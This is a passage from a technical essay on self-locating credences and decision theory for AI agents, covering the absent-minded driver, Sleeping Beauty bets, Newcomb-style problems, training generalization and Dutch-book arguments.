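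This is a good argument for thirding if the driver values each bet on its own, but it doesn't single out 0.53. The theorem relates the credence the driver should have on the road to the one he should have in the bar, and the relation is the same whatever c is. A thirder who continues with probability 2/3 gives himself a 4/5 chance of avoiding the area when he sees a junction, and he turns the second bet down. A halfer who follows EDT also turns it down, because he expects to take it twice on any trip that avoids the area. The theorem also assumes that the driver values only the bet at this junction, on the ground that he has no immediate control over his betting at the other one. Yet Milano and Perea, like Piccione and Rubinstein, doubt that a change of mind about his driving would happen only once.

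Milano and Perea's challenge to the ex ante standard is separate from the bets. The paradox rests on the assumption that the driver learns nothing when he reaches a junction. They reply that he learns he isn't already in the disastrous area, and that he is right to change his plan as a result. They also think he shouldn't bind himself in advance. If he commits to 2/3, he will regret it on the road, and committing to 0.53 makes no sense in the bar. Normally a person's present beliefs should match what she expects her later, better-informed beliefs to be. They argue that this principle doesn't apply here, because the driver can't tell when "later" has come.

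But Milano and Perea also consider a driver who must choose his strategy in advance and can't change it on the way. They say he should choose 2/3, since he is then effectively a passenger. Builders who fix a policy in training are in much the same position, so on this account too they should aim for 2/3. The dispute matters more for an agent that can still choose c on the road. Even then, a fleet of such agents would average 1.275 per trip, against 1.333 with the best plan, and a builder who cares about the fleet has little reason to accept the lower average.

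### In what sense are the credences there?

The claim that training hides a thirder inside the agent could mean that the thirding weights occur in the optimizer's computation, that the trained policy stores them, or that an observer can explain the policy by attributing them to it.

Whether the program computes reach weights depends on how it finds the slope. If an engineer enters the formula 4c − 3c² and the program differentiates it, the program computes no reach weights. A program that works on the decision tree multiplies probabilities on the way down, so it computes the reach weight of each junction, but it does not need to turn these weights into credences.

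If the program learns from simulated trips, the weights appear as frequencies. In nine typical trips at c = 2/3, three end in the disastrous area, two at home and four at the motel. The log contains nine decisions at the first junction and six at the second, a ratio of 3 to 2, even if it doesn't record which junction was which. Suppose the engineer credits every decision with the final payoff of its trip. The ten decisions to continue then earn a total of 16 (eight from the motel trips, worth 1 each, and two from the trips home, worth 4 each), and the five decisions to exit earn a total of 8. Both kinds of decision average 1.6, which is the thirder's 8/5. The engineer has therefore obtained a thirder's values by counting decisions, without taking a view about credences.

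The driver's trained policy is 2/3. It doesn't contain the credence 3/5, which can be worked out from it only with the decision tree. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with the same best policy but different credences. Death goes to whichever city, Damascus or Aleppo, he predicts a traveller will choose. The traveller gets 10 for avoiding him, 0 for meeting him in Damascus and 5 for meeting him in Aleppo. Suppose Death predicts by drawing one action at random from the traveller's policy. If she goes to Aleppo with probability c, her ex ante value is 20c − 15c², exactly five times the driver's, so her best policy is also 2/3.

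If Death makes his prediction by running a copy of the traveller, there are always two decision points, one for the copy and one for the traveller. Thirding then gives each a credence of 1/2, whereas in the driver's case it gives 3/5 and 2/5. These credences cannot be worked out from the final policy or the shape of the ex ante curve. A large network trained on many different tasks might develop some internal estimate of where it is, but the slope does not imply that it must, and one would have to inspect the network to find out.

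Attributing credences to a policy tells us little because it is easy to do. An observer who sees the driver continue two times in three can describe him as a thirder who follows CDT or as a halfer who follows EDT. Offering him bets may not settle which description is right, because a bet at a junction is another action in the tree, and both pairings track the ex ante value of taking it. In the bookmaker's scheme above, for example, the thirder with CDT values the junction bet at −0.4 and the halfer with EDT values it at −0.67. Both refuse because both values are negative, and the values differ only by a factor of 5/3, the expected number of junctions per trip.

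A bad policy can be more informative than a good one. Always pressing C in the three-button problem satisfies a thirder who follows CDT, but not a halfer who follows EDT, who would see that mixing L and R does better. Every policy that satisfies the halfer also satisfies the thirder, so the trained policy can rule out only the halfer. Even then, the optimizer may just have got stuck on a bad policy.

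*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows how far such attributions can go. It starts from Newcomb's problem, in which an agent may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects the agent to leave the transparent one. CDT normally recommends taking both, because the agent can no longer affect what is in them. Suppose, however, that the predictor tosses a coin. On Heads it fills the opaque box at random, and on Tails it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation leaves the transparent one, so its prediction is right 75% of the time. The agent then can't tell whether it is real or simulated, and thirding gives a probability of 1/3 that it is the simulation.

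With these credences, taking only the opaque box gains $1,000,000 with probability 1/3 and loses $1,000 with probability 2/3, for an expected gain of about $332,667. Ex ante, taking one box is worth $750,000 and taking both is worth $251,000. Dividing the difference, $499,000, by the expected number of decisions, 1.5, also gives about $332,667.

Cooper and colleagues then drop the requirement that anyone runs a simulation. In one of their cases, Dorothea faces a prisoner's dilemma against her twin, who must decide twice with her memory erased in between. Dorothea expects the twin's probability of cooperating to be a smooth function of her own. One can reproduce that function by imagining that, for each decision, the twin simulates Dorothea three times and follows the majority five times out of six. Dorothea should then assign probability 1/7 to being the real Dorothea and 6/7 to being one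 of the six simulations. With these credences, CDT is compatible with the best ex ante policy. They extend the approach to any dependence smooth enough to have a slope, and show that no reasonable rule for credences always works when the dependence has sudden jumps. Nobody in the story simulates Dorothea, so the 6/7 looks more like a description of how her twin's behaviour varies with hers than a belief she must hold.

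### Are the credences idle?

One can also object that the credences are unnecessary even in the two pairings that succeed. When the policy can reach an information set, a thirder who follows CDT divides all the slopes there by the same positive number. This leaves their order unchanged, so he could skip the division. Skipping it even helps when the policy never reaches the set, because the divisor is then zero and the credences are undefined. A halfer who follows EDT divides the probability of a trip among its junctions, then adds the shares back together because his choice applies at all of them, so he could use the undivided probability from the start.

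The objection is right about halving with EDT. The halfer would still choose 2/3 however he split a trip's probability between its junctions, even if he gave it all to the first. For thirding with CDT, the objection is right only that the weights don't need to be divided by their total. The ratio between them matters, because the same procedure ends at 0.743 if it uses the halfer's ratio instead of the thirder's. An optimizer that works through the tree therefore relies on the ratio of 3 to 2, whether or not anyone calls it a belief. It can avoid the ratio only if it is given the finished formula for the ex ante value, and whoever derived that formula had to multiply the same probabilities along the same paths.

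Dividing by the total, 1 + c, also affects the choice when the agent compares whole policies, because the total then changes with the policy. This is where the thirder who follows EDT goes wrong. Without the division, he would maximize 8c − 6c², which is twice the ex ante value, and would arrive at 2/3. But that works only because the disastrous area is worth 0. Adding 1 to all three payoffs should not change anyone's choice, yet it moves the peak of his undivided sum to 3/4.

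### Learners that estimate the value of actions

Many reinforcement learning systems are value-based. They keep a running estimate of how much reward each action brings and mostly take the action with the highest estimate, instead of following the gradient of the ex ante value. Bell and colleagues studied these systems in problems where the outcome depends on the agent's policy as well as its action. They proved that if such a system keeps exploring and its estimates become accurate, it can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning one where every action the agent might take has the highest expected reward given that the agent follows that policy.

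Such a policy need not be a good one. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing, the other box holds 5, and the predictor draws its prediction from the agent's policy. Always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5. But under any given policy, the agent earns 5 more on average when it takes both boxes than when it takes one, so taking both is the only ratifiable policy. Yet making one-boxing more probable raises the ex ante value, since each unit of added probability gains 10 through the prediction and loses 5 through the choice. The learner's records reflect only the loss, because they contain its choices but not the predictor's draw from its policy. It therefore learns the policy of a CDT agent who is certain it is not a simulation.

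A learner that takes the best-looking action except for a shrinking share of random exploration can't hold a probability of 2/3, so it never converges in the Damascus problem. A softmax learner, which favours better-looking actions by degrees and becomes more decisive over time, reliably reached 2/3 in simulations as long as it became decisive slowly enough. Bell and colleagues left imperfect memory to later work, along with policy-gradient methods, which do try to follow the slope. The identity does show that in Newcomb's problem, a policy-gradient method's estimate of the slope will miss the same gain of 10 if it learns from a log of the agent's own choices that leaves out the predictor's draw.

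## What does a trained policy do in a situation that training never contained?

Training follows the slope of the ex ante value, which weights each decision point by how often the agent reaches it, so a point the agent never reaches in training has zero weight. Suppose the absent-minded driver is a program whose dashboard is either blank or shows the message "restored from a backup". The policy continues with probability c when the dashboard is blank and with probability r when the message appears. Nobody restores the program during training, so the ex ante value is still 4c − 3c², which doesn't contain r. With c = 2/3, the policy is worth 4/3 whether the program always exits when the message appears, always continues or tosses a coin. The CDT test that Tewolde and colleagues use also accepts any r.

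Suppose that a restored program makes one training trip in a million, with the message on at both exits. The ex ante value becomes 0.999999(4c − 3c²) + 0.000001(4r − 3r²). The best r is 2/3 for any positive probability of a restored trip, but here the slope for r is a millionth of what it would be if every trip were restored. A program that always exits on seeing the message loses about 0.0000013 per trip on average, too little for engineers to notice. If each step adds a tenth of the slope, c rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in one step, while r takes about 1.5 million steps to make the same move. If the engineers train on sampled trips, a run of a million trips has a 37% chance of including no restored program.

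If r were a separate entry in a table, it would stay close to its starting value. In a neural network, the same weights produce both probabilities, so training c also moves r. A network whose output doesn't depend on the dashboard will continue with probability 2/3 when the message is on. Another might always exit when the text is unfamiliar. Both get the same training score, so which one the engineers get depends on the network's design, its starting weights and any earlier training.

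Carrying over the probability 2/3 is not always right either. Suppose a garage restores the program only after breakdowns between the two exits. The message then means that the next exit is the second, where exiting is worth 4 and continuing with probability 2/3 has an expected value of only 2.

### Staying optimal after a mistake

Game theorists have a similar problem with threats. A player's strategy can be a best response ex ante even if it includes a threat she would not want to carry out, as long as the other players' strategies mean she never has to. Sequential equilibrium, which Kreps and Wilson introduced in 1982, excludes such strategies by requiring each player to act optimally at every information set, including those that play never reaches.

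Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, extend this idea to forgetful players. Their players commit to a strategy before the game, but choose one that remains optimal if play leaves the expected path. In a shorter version with the same title, Halpern and Pass (2016) say that this standard fits especially well when players choose an algorithm, which is roughly what an agent's builders do.

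Suppose the driver's program can also pull over before the first exit and call a garage, which restores it from a backup and returns it to the start of the highway, at a cost of 1. The message is then on at both exits. Pulling over is worth at most 4/3 − 1 = 1/3, so the best policy never does it, and the ex ante value again leaves r open. Halpern and Pass consider policies that give every action at least a small probability. They take the beliefs at an unreached information set to be the limit of the beliefs under such policies as that minimum probability shrinks to zero. If the program pulls over by mistake with probability ε, the restored trips contribute ε(4r − 3r² − 1) to the ex ante value. The best r is 2/3 for every ε > 0, so the definition requires r = 2/3.

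In this definition, Halpern and Pass set the agent's belief in each point to the probability that the agent ever reaches it, given that the agent reaches the information set. For the original driver, this is 1 for the first exit and 2/3 for the second. These add up to more than 1 because one trip can reach both exits, and they match neither a thirder's beliefs nor a halfer's. A driver who reconsiders his policy at this information set is choosing for the whole trip from the first exit onwards, so he gets the same answer as in the bar.

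Halpern and Pass also limit which changes of plan an agent can consider. In an example from Piccione and Rubinstein, chance goes left or right with equal probability and the agent sees which. It can stop and get 2, or continue, forget what it saw and guess. If chance went left, guessing left gives 3 and guessing right gives −6. If chance went right, guessing right gives 4 and guessing left gives −2. The best plan is to stop after left, and to continue after right and guess right, which averages 3. An agent that sees left would prefer to continue and guess left, for 3 instead of 2. But by the time it guesses, it can't tell which way chance went, so a policy of guessing left would also apply after right, where it would get −2 instead of 4. Halpern and Pass rule out this change by letting the agent revise its behaviour only at information sets that lie entirely after the point where it reconsiders.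 They also consider changes at several information sets at once, to exclude the inferior plan of continuing only after left and guessing left, which averages 2.5.

The definition assumes that the agent remembers its policy. If the payoffs after right mirrored those after left, two opposite plans would be equally good, and an agent that had forgotten which one it adopted couldn't work out what to guess. A trained network doesn't have this problem, because its weights contain the policy.

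The definition also presupposes a complete tree. Only the players' actions tremble, so a chance event with probability zero in the tree keeps that probability. A tremble can lead to the message if the program itself can call the garage, but if an outsider restores the program, the builders must first give that event a positive probability or treat the outsider as another player. And if two different mistakes lead to the same message, the agent's beliefs depend on which mistake's probability shrinks faster. The definition doesn't specify this, so it can permit more than one behaviour.

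Builders can imitate the trembles by making the agent take every action with some minimum probability ε during training. The training data then includes situations that the agent reaches by mistake, though with a weight of only ε after one mistake, or ε² after two independent mistakes.

### When the tree lacks a branch

Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, study players who don't know all the possible moves. Their model has a full tree with every physical move, and smaller trees that omit some moves. The model specifies which tree the player has in mind at each point in the full tree.

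Suppose new hardware lets the car park at the roadside, but its AI has no information about parking and knows only that it can hand the wheel back or keep it. The car is then at a point with three actions, while the AI's information set lies in a smaller tree with two. If the AI chooses to keep the wheel in the smaller tree, it also keeps it in the full tree, but it can't choose to park. If it later learns about parking, its information set will lie in the full tree, so its strategy also needs an entry for that information set.

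A complete strategy in this model lists what the player would do at every information set in every tree, but before play begins she can plan only for the tree she has in mind. Foo and Schipper therefore conclude that a strategy "cannot be conceived as an ex ante plan of action". It partly describes what she would do if she came to see the game differently. In the model, she also expects to keep her present view of the game, even when play is about to change it.

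The insurer who replays accidents on a server puts the builders in this position, because their tree lacks the full tree's branch for the server. If a replayed AI receives the same input as on the road, it does what training taught it to do on the road. If some detail reveals the server, the AI has an input for which the builders made no plan. Foo and Schipper's theorem doesn't cover repeated replays, because its perfect-recall condition rules out absentmindedness, and they say they have nothing to contribute on that subject. Only someone who knows the full tree can write down their model, so the builders can't use it to find the missing branch.

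### Cases the simulator could have produced

Builders have better grounds for confidence in a policy that meets a careless driver, black ice, a trailer and a dead camera all at once if training included each of these separately. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested something similar with two small language models, Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning in five text environments: an online shop (WebShop), a quiz with a search engine (SearchQA), a Minecraft crafting game (TextCraft), a household (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). They split each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones. After training only on easy shopping tasks, the larger model's score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5 out of 100. Training on the hard tasks themselves raised it to 81.4, so the easy tasks were enough to produce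 most of that gain.

Rare cases are harder for a policy to handle when they call for different behaviour from common ones. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents to guide a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. In most training mazes the cheese was in the top left corner, so going to the corner scored almost as well as going to the cheese. The share of training mazes with the cheese elsewhere ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The agents were tested on mazes with the cheese elsewhere. When training drew mazes at random from a fixed mixture, the standard way to widen a training distribution, agents failed the test unless about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese outside the corner. In a variant where the cheese usually lay on a dish, it was enough for 1% of the training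 mazes to have the cheese off the dish.

Their first theorem explains why rare exceptions are a problem. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and exceptions make up a share α of training, failing on all of them lowers a policy's value by at most α. Training that stops within α of the best value can therefore produce a policy that fails on every exception. For the same reason, the one-in-a-million message had almost no effect on r.

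Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a different objective, minimax regret. Regret is the difference between the best possible score in a maze and the score the agent gets. During training, a second program looks for mazes with high regret and gives them to the agent more often, so how much a maze counts depends mainly on how badly the agent does in it. In the corner mazes, every version of this method worked with 1% exceptions. The strongest version, which could edit mazes and had access to the best possible score, worked in all three environments at every positive share of exceptions they tried.

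The other versions were less reliable. When the second program had to estimate the best score from the agent's past attempts, one version did worse than random sampling in a harder game with keys and chests. When the mixture contained no exceptions, the method could succeed only if the editing could create them. The method also needs a correct reward in the exceptional cases.

This approach could help with the backup message if the simulator can produce the message. A program that always exits on seeing it has a regret of 4/3 on restored trips, however rare they are, so the search would favour those trips once it found them. The main guarantee assumes that the agent can see which maze it is in. For agents with less information, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a modified version that allows for the regret that no single policy could avoid. A self-locating agent would need this version.

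### Familiar cases with new numbers

Widening the training distribution helps only if it varies the right quantity. Suppose the car's input includes the share p of drivers in the region who are careless and the number n of dangerous moments each careless driver has. As before, handing the wheel back to a careful driver is worth 3, and keeping it from a careless one is worth 2 each time. Handing back is then the better policy when 3(1 − p) is greater than 2pn.

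If the builders vary p in training but leave n at 2, the rule "hand back if p is below 3/7" gets a perfect training score, although it ignores n. In a region with p = 0.3 and n = 5, a network that learned this rule hands the wheel back, which is worth 2.1 per driver, while keeping the wheel is worth 3. Every training example had two interventions per careless driver, so the network never had to learn how the right action depends on that number.

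The builders can fix this by varying n in training too, as long as values other than 2 are common enough to affect what the network learns. The maze results suggest that a small share of them may not be enough, though the 10% and 1% thresholds come from small grid worlds and may not apply to cars. If n later turns out to be 300, the network has to extrapolate, and the builders still can't tell from the training score whether it will do so correctly.

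Random perturbation requires fewer resources. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, another small language model, in one of four environments at a time and tested it in the other three. In their preliminary experiments, performance in unseen environments fell as the score in the training environment rose. Adding small amounts of irrelevant text to the agent's observations consistently improved performance in unseen environments. They think this is because the agent must learn to pick out the information that matters. They also found that realism was not the main factor in how well training transferred. Training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, led to better results in a simulated laboratory than training in a simulated household, although the laboratory tasks resemble household ones.

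For self-location, this remedy could backfire. The added text never affects the right action, so training rewards the agent for ignoring it. The message "Restored from a backup" then looks like one more irrelevant line. Ignoring it does no harm if the restored program faces the same trip as before. But if the garage restores programs only between the two exits, a program that ignores the message gets 2 on average instead of 4.

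### Cases outside the builders' model

The closest evidence about situations the builders never imagined comes from agents tested in environments they had not trained in. The table gives scores out of 100 for the larger model that Xi and colleagues trained.

| Trained in | Gain in that environment | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 57.9 | 4.8 |
| SearchQA | 14.9 | 5.9 |
| TextCraft | 47.3 | 6.7 |
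| ALFWorld | 65.4 | 3.1 |
| BabyAI | 21.8 | −3.2 |

The larger model gains an average of about 41 points in the environment it was trained in and 3.4 elsewhere. The smaller model gains 51 and 3.3. Individual results vary widely. Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, probably because both tasks involve searching. Training on BabyAI instead lowered that score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list. That can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training.

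None of these environments copies the agent or erases its memory. The agent's context contains the whole episode so far, so it can always tell which step it is on. The scores also measure how much skill carries over, whereas an agent in a self-locating situation could have all the skill it needs and still follow the wrong policy. The models are small by 2026 standards, and larger ones may generalize better. Still, the BabyAI result shows that an agent can score well in training and have a habit that does harm elsewhere, which a builder who looked only at the training score would not notice.

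Once an unforeseen situation is discovered, the builders can train on it. Xi and colleagues found that such continued training often works well. After the larger model had trained on WebShop, further training on TextCraft brought its TextCraft score to 82.5, slightly above the 80.9 it reached by training on TextCraft alone, while its WebShop score hardly changed (86.5 before, 86.3 after). *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments? (2025)* reports less encouraging results for environments that differ greatly from a model's earlier training, such as Sokoban and Sudoku. There, the agent explored less after standard reinforcement learning. The success rate of its most probable attempt rose slightly, but the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeded fell.

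Continued training also comes too late for the first encounters, and it requires records. The car keeps no log of its interventions, and the insurer may not share what happened on its server. Even with complete records, the builders would have to decide how much the replays count. Suppose one dangerous moment in 1,000 ends in a wreck, and the insurer replays each wreck 300 times. Then about 23% of the sessions in which the AI finds itself taking over take place on the server. If the builders treat each session as a training episode, the replays get 23% of the weight. If they score each driver's whole history, they must decide whether the replays belong to that history and how much a good outcome on the server is worth.

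## What must an agent be given to locate itself at run time and act well?

An agent that reasons at run time can take account of a number that never varied in training, as long as it knows the number and uses it correctly. In a bet modelled on the Sleeping Beauty problem, an agent can easily know the number and still misuse it. A program wakes up once if a fair coin lands Heads and N times if it lands Tails, and it remembers nothing from one awakening to the next. Each time it wakes, it can accept a bet that wins b if the coin landed Heads and loses 1 if it landed Tails.

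A program that always accepts wins b in half of all runs and loses N in the other half, so its ex ante value is (b − N)/2, and it should accept only if b is greater than N. But if N was 2 in every training run, a program that accepts whenever b is above 2 gets a perfect training score. If N is later 5 and b is 3, that program still accepts and loses an average of 1 per run.

### What each pairing does with N

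A thirder who wakes up and knows that N is 5 gives Heads a credence of 1/6, because there are six possible awakenings with equal reach weight. If the thirder uses CDT, the current choice affects only the current bet, so accepting is worth (3 − 5)/6, or about −0.33. A halfer gives Heads a credence of 1/2. If the halfer uses EDT, accepting now means accepting at all five Tails awakenings, so accepting is worth (3 − 5)/2, or −1. Both agents decline because both values are negative.

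| | Value of accepting | Accepts if b is above | N = 5, b = 3 | N = 5, b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante value | (b − N)/2 | N | −1 | 2.5 |
| Thirding with CDT | (b − N)/(N + 1) | N | −0.33 | 0.83 |
| Halving with EDT | (b − N)/2 | N | −1 | 2.5 |
| Halving with CDT | (b − 1)/2 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Thirding with EDT | (b − N²)/(N + 1) | N² | −3.67 | −2.5 |

A halfer who follows CDT ignores N, so it accepts the bet at b = 3 even if it knows that N is 300. It does worse than the trained program, which at least declines when b is between 1 and 2. A thirder who follows EDT uses N twice and so turns down the bet at b = 10, which is worth 2.5 per run. The two pairings that get the threshold right also gave the absent-minded driver his best plan.

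The builders could vary N during training, just as they could vary the number of dangerous moments per careless driver. "Accept if b is greater than N" is a simple rule, and a network that had practised with N from 1 to 10 would probably learn it. It would then decline at N = 5 and b = 3 without computing a credence. But this works only if the builders realize before training that N can vary. An agent that reasons at run time needs to know N only when it decides, but it also needs several other things.

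### A model, and a way of counting

The agent needs a model in which its present observation is possible. For the bet, the model must contain the two results of the toss, their probabilities, the number of awakenings after each, what the program sees at each awakening, and the payoffs. The formal work assumes the agent has all this. Tewolde and colleagues, for example, assume in their 2023 paper that the player always knows the full structure of the game. They also point out that it is clear what an AI agent will remember and forget, while this is much harder to predict for a person. Builders can therefore model the agent's memory accurately, even if they are unsure about the rest.

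*Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (Briggs 2009) describes a convenient way to store self-locating beliefs. Ordinary conditioning handles the passage of time badly because it works only on evidence that the old beliefs allowed. Someone who believed it was noon and now sees that it is 12:01 has learned something that contradicts the old belief. Briggs therefore divides a belief state into two parts. One gives a probability to each possible history, as seen by someone outside it. The other counts the positions in each history that the agent might occupy.

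For the bet, the probabilities are 1/2 and 1/2, and the counts are 1 and 5. The halfer judges the coin by the probabilities alone, while the thirder weights them by the counts. If the program's input shows that this is the first awakening, both counts become 1 and the two rules agree.

### Which positions are the agent's own?

The agent also needs a rule for which positions to count. Suppose that on Tails the program wakes up only twice. A network that needs less compute, trained to copy the program's choices exactly, handles the other three awakenings and bets from the same account. With b = 3, if the program is a thirder, follows CDT and counts only its own awakenings, it values the bet at (3 − 2)/3 and accepts. The network does too, and the account loses 1 per run on average. If the program also counts the network's awakenings as positions it might occupy, it declines.

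Cooper and colleagues suggest that the wider count may be justified because whether an agent identifies with something should depend only on how that thing behaves or functions. On this view, if an agent believes that something will act exactly as the agent does, it should treat that thing as a copy of itself. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the agent would count the prediction among its own positions even if the predictor didn't literally simulate it.

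It is odd for the program to believe it might be a network with a different design, which may not process the input in the same way. A halfer that follows EDT can avoid that belief. It keeps its credence in Heads at 1/2, treats accepting as evidence that the network also accepts, and arrives at −1. But to predict the results of its choice, it still has to know that the network copies it, and the thirder needs the same fact to form its credence.

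At every awakening, the agent must also value the outcome of the whole run. Conitzer imagines a myopic Beauty who receives her reward, such as chocolate, right after each choice and cares about nothing later. If the program likewise values only its current bet, its choices at other awakenings don't affect its reward, so CDT and EDT recommend the same act. At N = 5 and b = 3, a thirder still declines, but a halfer now accepts under either rule because it assigns equal probability to winning 3 and losing 1. Halving with EDT is therefore safe only if the builders give the agent a utility function that covers the whole run.

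### When the model has no place for the observation

An unforeseen situation can make this agent fail too. Suppose the program wakes up and sees "replay 212" on its screen, but no history in its model contains that message, so every count is zero. Thirding would then require dividing zero by zero, and halving requires at least one history that contains the observation.

Briggs notes that ordinary conditioning has the same difficulty when the evidence had a probability of zero. There are many ways to define a conditional probability for such a case, and the agent's earlier credences do not favour one over another. The trained driver faced a similar gap with the "restored from a backup" message, but a trained network will still produce some action. A program that only follows the rules above will not produce one, so its builders have to add either a fallback, such as stopping and asking for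 help, or a way to extend its model.

The program can detect that something is wrong when its counts are all zero, but it gets no such sign if its model leaves out the true explanation and still allows the observation. Suppose the program's model has N = 2, someone has changed the set-up to N = 5, and each awakening looks the same as before. A thirder who follows CDT values the bet at (3 − 2)/3, accepts, and loses 1 per run on average. The trained program made the same choice and lost the same amount.

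An agent could try to protect itself by reserving some probability for explanations it has not thought of. To use that probability in the bet, it would have to estimate how many awakenings those explanations involve and what it would win or lose in them, and the label "something else" gives it no basis for either estimate.

### Which pairings avoid a sure loss?

Even if the model is right, an agent can lose money by combining a credence rule with the wrong decision rule. Philosophers often test for this with a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss.

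A halfer who follows CDT accepts the bet at N = 5 and b = 3. Before the coin toss, a bookmaker also offers the agent a bet that wins 4.10 on Tails and loses 4 on Heads. The agent accepts, because this bet is worth 0.05 on average. If the coin falls Heads, the agent loses 4 and wins 3, a net loss of 1. If it falls Tails, the agent wins 4.10 and then loses 1 five times, a net loss of 0.90. Hitchcock published a scheme of this kind in 2004. The scheme fails against a halfer who follows EDT, because that agent foresees the five losses and declines the bet at the awakenings.

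Briggs found a matching scheme against thirders who follow EDT. With N = 5, the bookmaker reverses the bet, so the agent loses 10 on Heads and wins 1 at each Tails awakening. The agent values this at (25 − 10)/6, or 2.5, and accepts. Before the toss it has also accepted a bet that wins 7.60 on Heads and loses 7.50 on Tails. Its total loss is 2.40 on Heads and 2.50 on Tails.

Briggs also proved that thirders who follow CDT and halfers who follow EDT are safe from Dutch books under certain conditions. The proof, in a chapter that later became a 2010 article, begins by showing that both accept a bet only if this sum is positive:

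*sum, over the possible histories, of (probability of the history) × (number of awakenings in it) × (payoff at each awakening)*

For the bet, the sum is b/2 − N/2. The thirder's expected payoff is this sum divided by the expected number of awakenings, a number that is always positive. Under EDT, the halfer calculates the sum itself, because it multiplies each payoff by the number of times it expects to receive that payoff.

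The proof then compares this agent with an imaginary one that never loses track of time and bets only once per run, for correspondingly larger stakes. In the example, the imaginary agent wins b on Heads and loses N on Tails. Teller proved in 1973 that such an agent is safe from a sure loss if it updates its probabilities by conditioning. Any Dutch book against the forgetful agent would translate into one against the imaginary agent, so the forgetful agent is also safe from a sure loss.

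The proof assumes the agent is certain that it will bet the same way at all indistinguishable awakenings in a run. Accepting a bet must give the agent no evidence about how the coin fell and have no effect except the payoff. The agent must also know the terms, including when it will receive an offer.

Without that knowledge, even an agent with one of the two sound pairings can suffer a sure loss. Suppose the agent accepts a bet before the toss that wins 2.10 on Heads and loses 2 on Tails. It also believes that the bookmaker will offer a second bet at every awakening, which loses 3 on Heads and wins 1 on Tails. With N = 5, a thirder who follows CDT and a halfer who follows EDT both accept the second bet. But the bookmaker offers it only at the first awakening, so the agent loses 0.90 in total on Heads and 1 on Tails. If the agent had known the plan, it would have realized on receiving the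 offer that this was the first awakening, given Heads a probability of 1/2, and declined.

Halpern proposed a scheme of this sort against thirders. Briggs, following Hitchcock, does not count it as a Dutch book, because it exploits the agent's ignorance and reveals no incoherence in its beliefs. That is right if the question is whether thirding is rational. But a builder has to worry about ignorance as well as incoherence, since an agent with a coherent rule and a false model still loses the money.

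### How much detail should the agent notice?

Briggs gives one reason to prefer thirding that does not depend on bets, using a case from Titelbaum. Beauty sees a red sheet of paper on one day and a blue sheet on the other, and a die roll decides the order. The colour is irrelevant to the coin, yet seeing a red sheet lowers a halfer's credence in Heads from 1/2 to 1/3, because a red sheet is certain to appear at some awakening if she wakes twice but has only an even chance of appearing if she wakes once. A thirder's credence stays at 1/3.

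Instead of using coloured paper, Beauty can toss a coin ten times whenever she wakes up and note the sequence, which will almost certainly differ between awakenings. With N = 5, a halfer's credence in Heads then falls from 0.5 to about 0.167, practically the same as the thirder's 1/6. An AI agent's input usually contains plenty of incidental detail, such as camera noise or the exact wording of a request, so its awakenings will seldom look identical.

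A halfer who follows EDT must then be careful about what it treats its choice as evidence for. If it still assumes that it will make the same choice at all five Tails awakenings, its threshold rises from 5 to nearly 25. Builders could have the agent ignore details that are irrelevant to the decision, but they would need to specify which ones. A thirder who follows CDT needs no such filter here, because its credence and threshold are the same with or without the ten tosses.

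### When thirding with CDT earns the most

Conitzer showed in 2015 that a thirder who follows CDT maximizes the ex ante payout in additive games. This theorem is more useful to builders than a guarantee against Dutch books, because an agent can avoid every Dutch book by declining all bets. The theorem also covers choices other than bets and agents whose observations differ between awakenings.

A game is additive if chance alone determines how many awakenings there are and what the agent knows at each, and if the effect of each action on the total payout does not depend on the agent's other actions. The N-awakenings bet meets both conditions. It would fail the first if a loss shut the program down for the rest of the run, and the second if there were a bonus for accepting exactly once.

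The proof starts from the expected total payout. Since each awakening contributes separately, one can write it as

*sum, over all possible awakenings, of (probability of the chance result that leads to it) × (payoff of the action there)*

and then group the awakenings by information set. The agent must act alike throughout a set, and in an additive game its choice in one set has no effect on the others. It therefore earns the most by maximizing each set's contribution separately.

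In an additive game, the reach weight of an awakening is the probability of the chance result that leads to it. A thirder divides these weights by their total (3 in the bet with N = 5), which the agent's actions can't change, so the act with the highest expected payoff now also maximizes the set's contribution. A halfer gives the Heads awakening probability 1/2 and each Tails awakening 1/10. Under CDT it therefore gives the single win five times as much weight as each of the five losses, and it accepts bets that it should decline.

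Conitzer doesn't think this settles what Beauty should believe. A committed halfer could reply that, once awake, she should maximize her expected payout given her present beliefs and stop caring about the ex ante average. That reply doesn't help builders much, because the average is what they end up with.

The guarantee holds only in additive games. In other games, an agent that follows CDT may fail to coordinate with itself, as in the three-button problem. Halving with EDT can fail even in an additive game when a choice is evidence about other information sets. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2017) shows how this weakness can lead to a sure loss.

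### Why separate beliefs from decisions?

A policy that compares b with N does as well in the bet as an agent that forms credences. Conitzer argued in 2019 that an agent should still form beliefs first and then decide, because it can then use the many tools AI researchers already have for probabilistic reasoning and for decision making. He expects these tools to generalize to self-locating beliefs, but they need extending. One example is the Bayesian network, a diagram of which uncertain quantities depend on which others, together with the algorithms that calculate probabilities from it.

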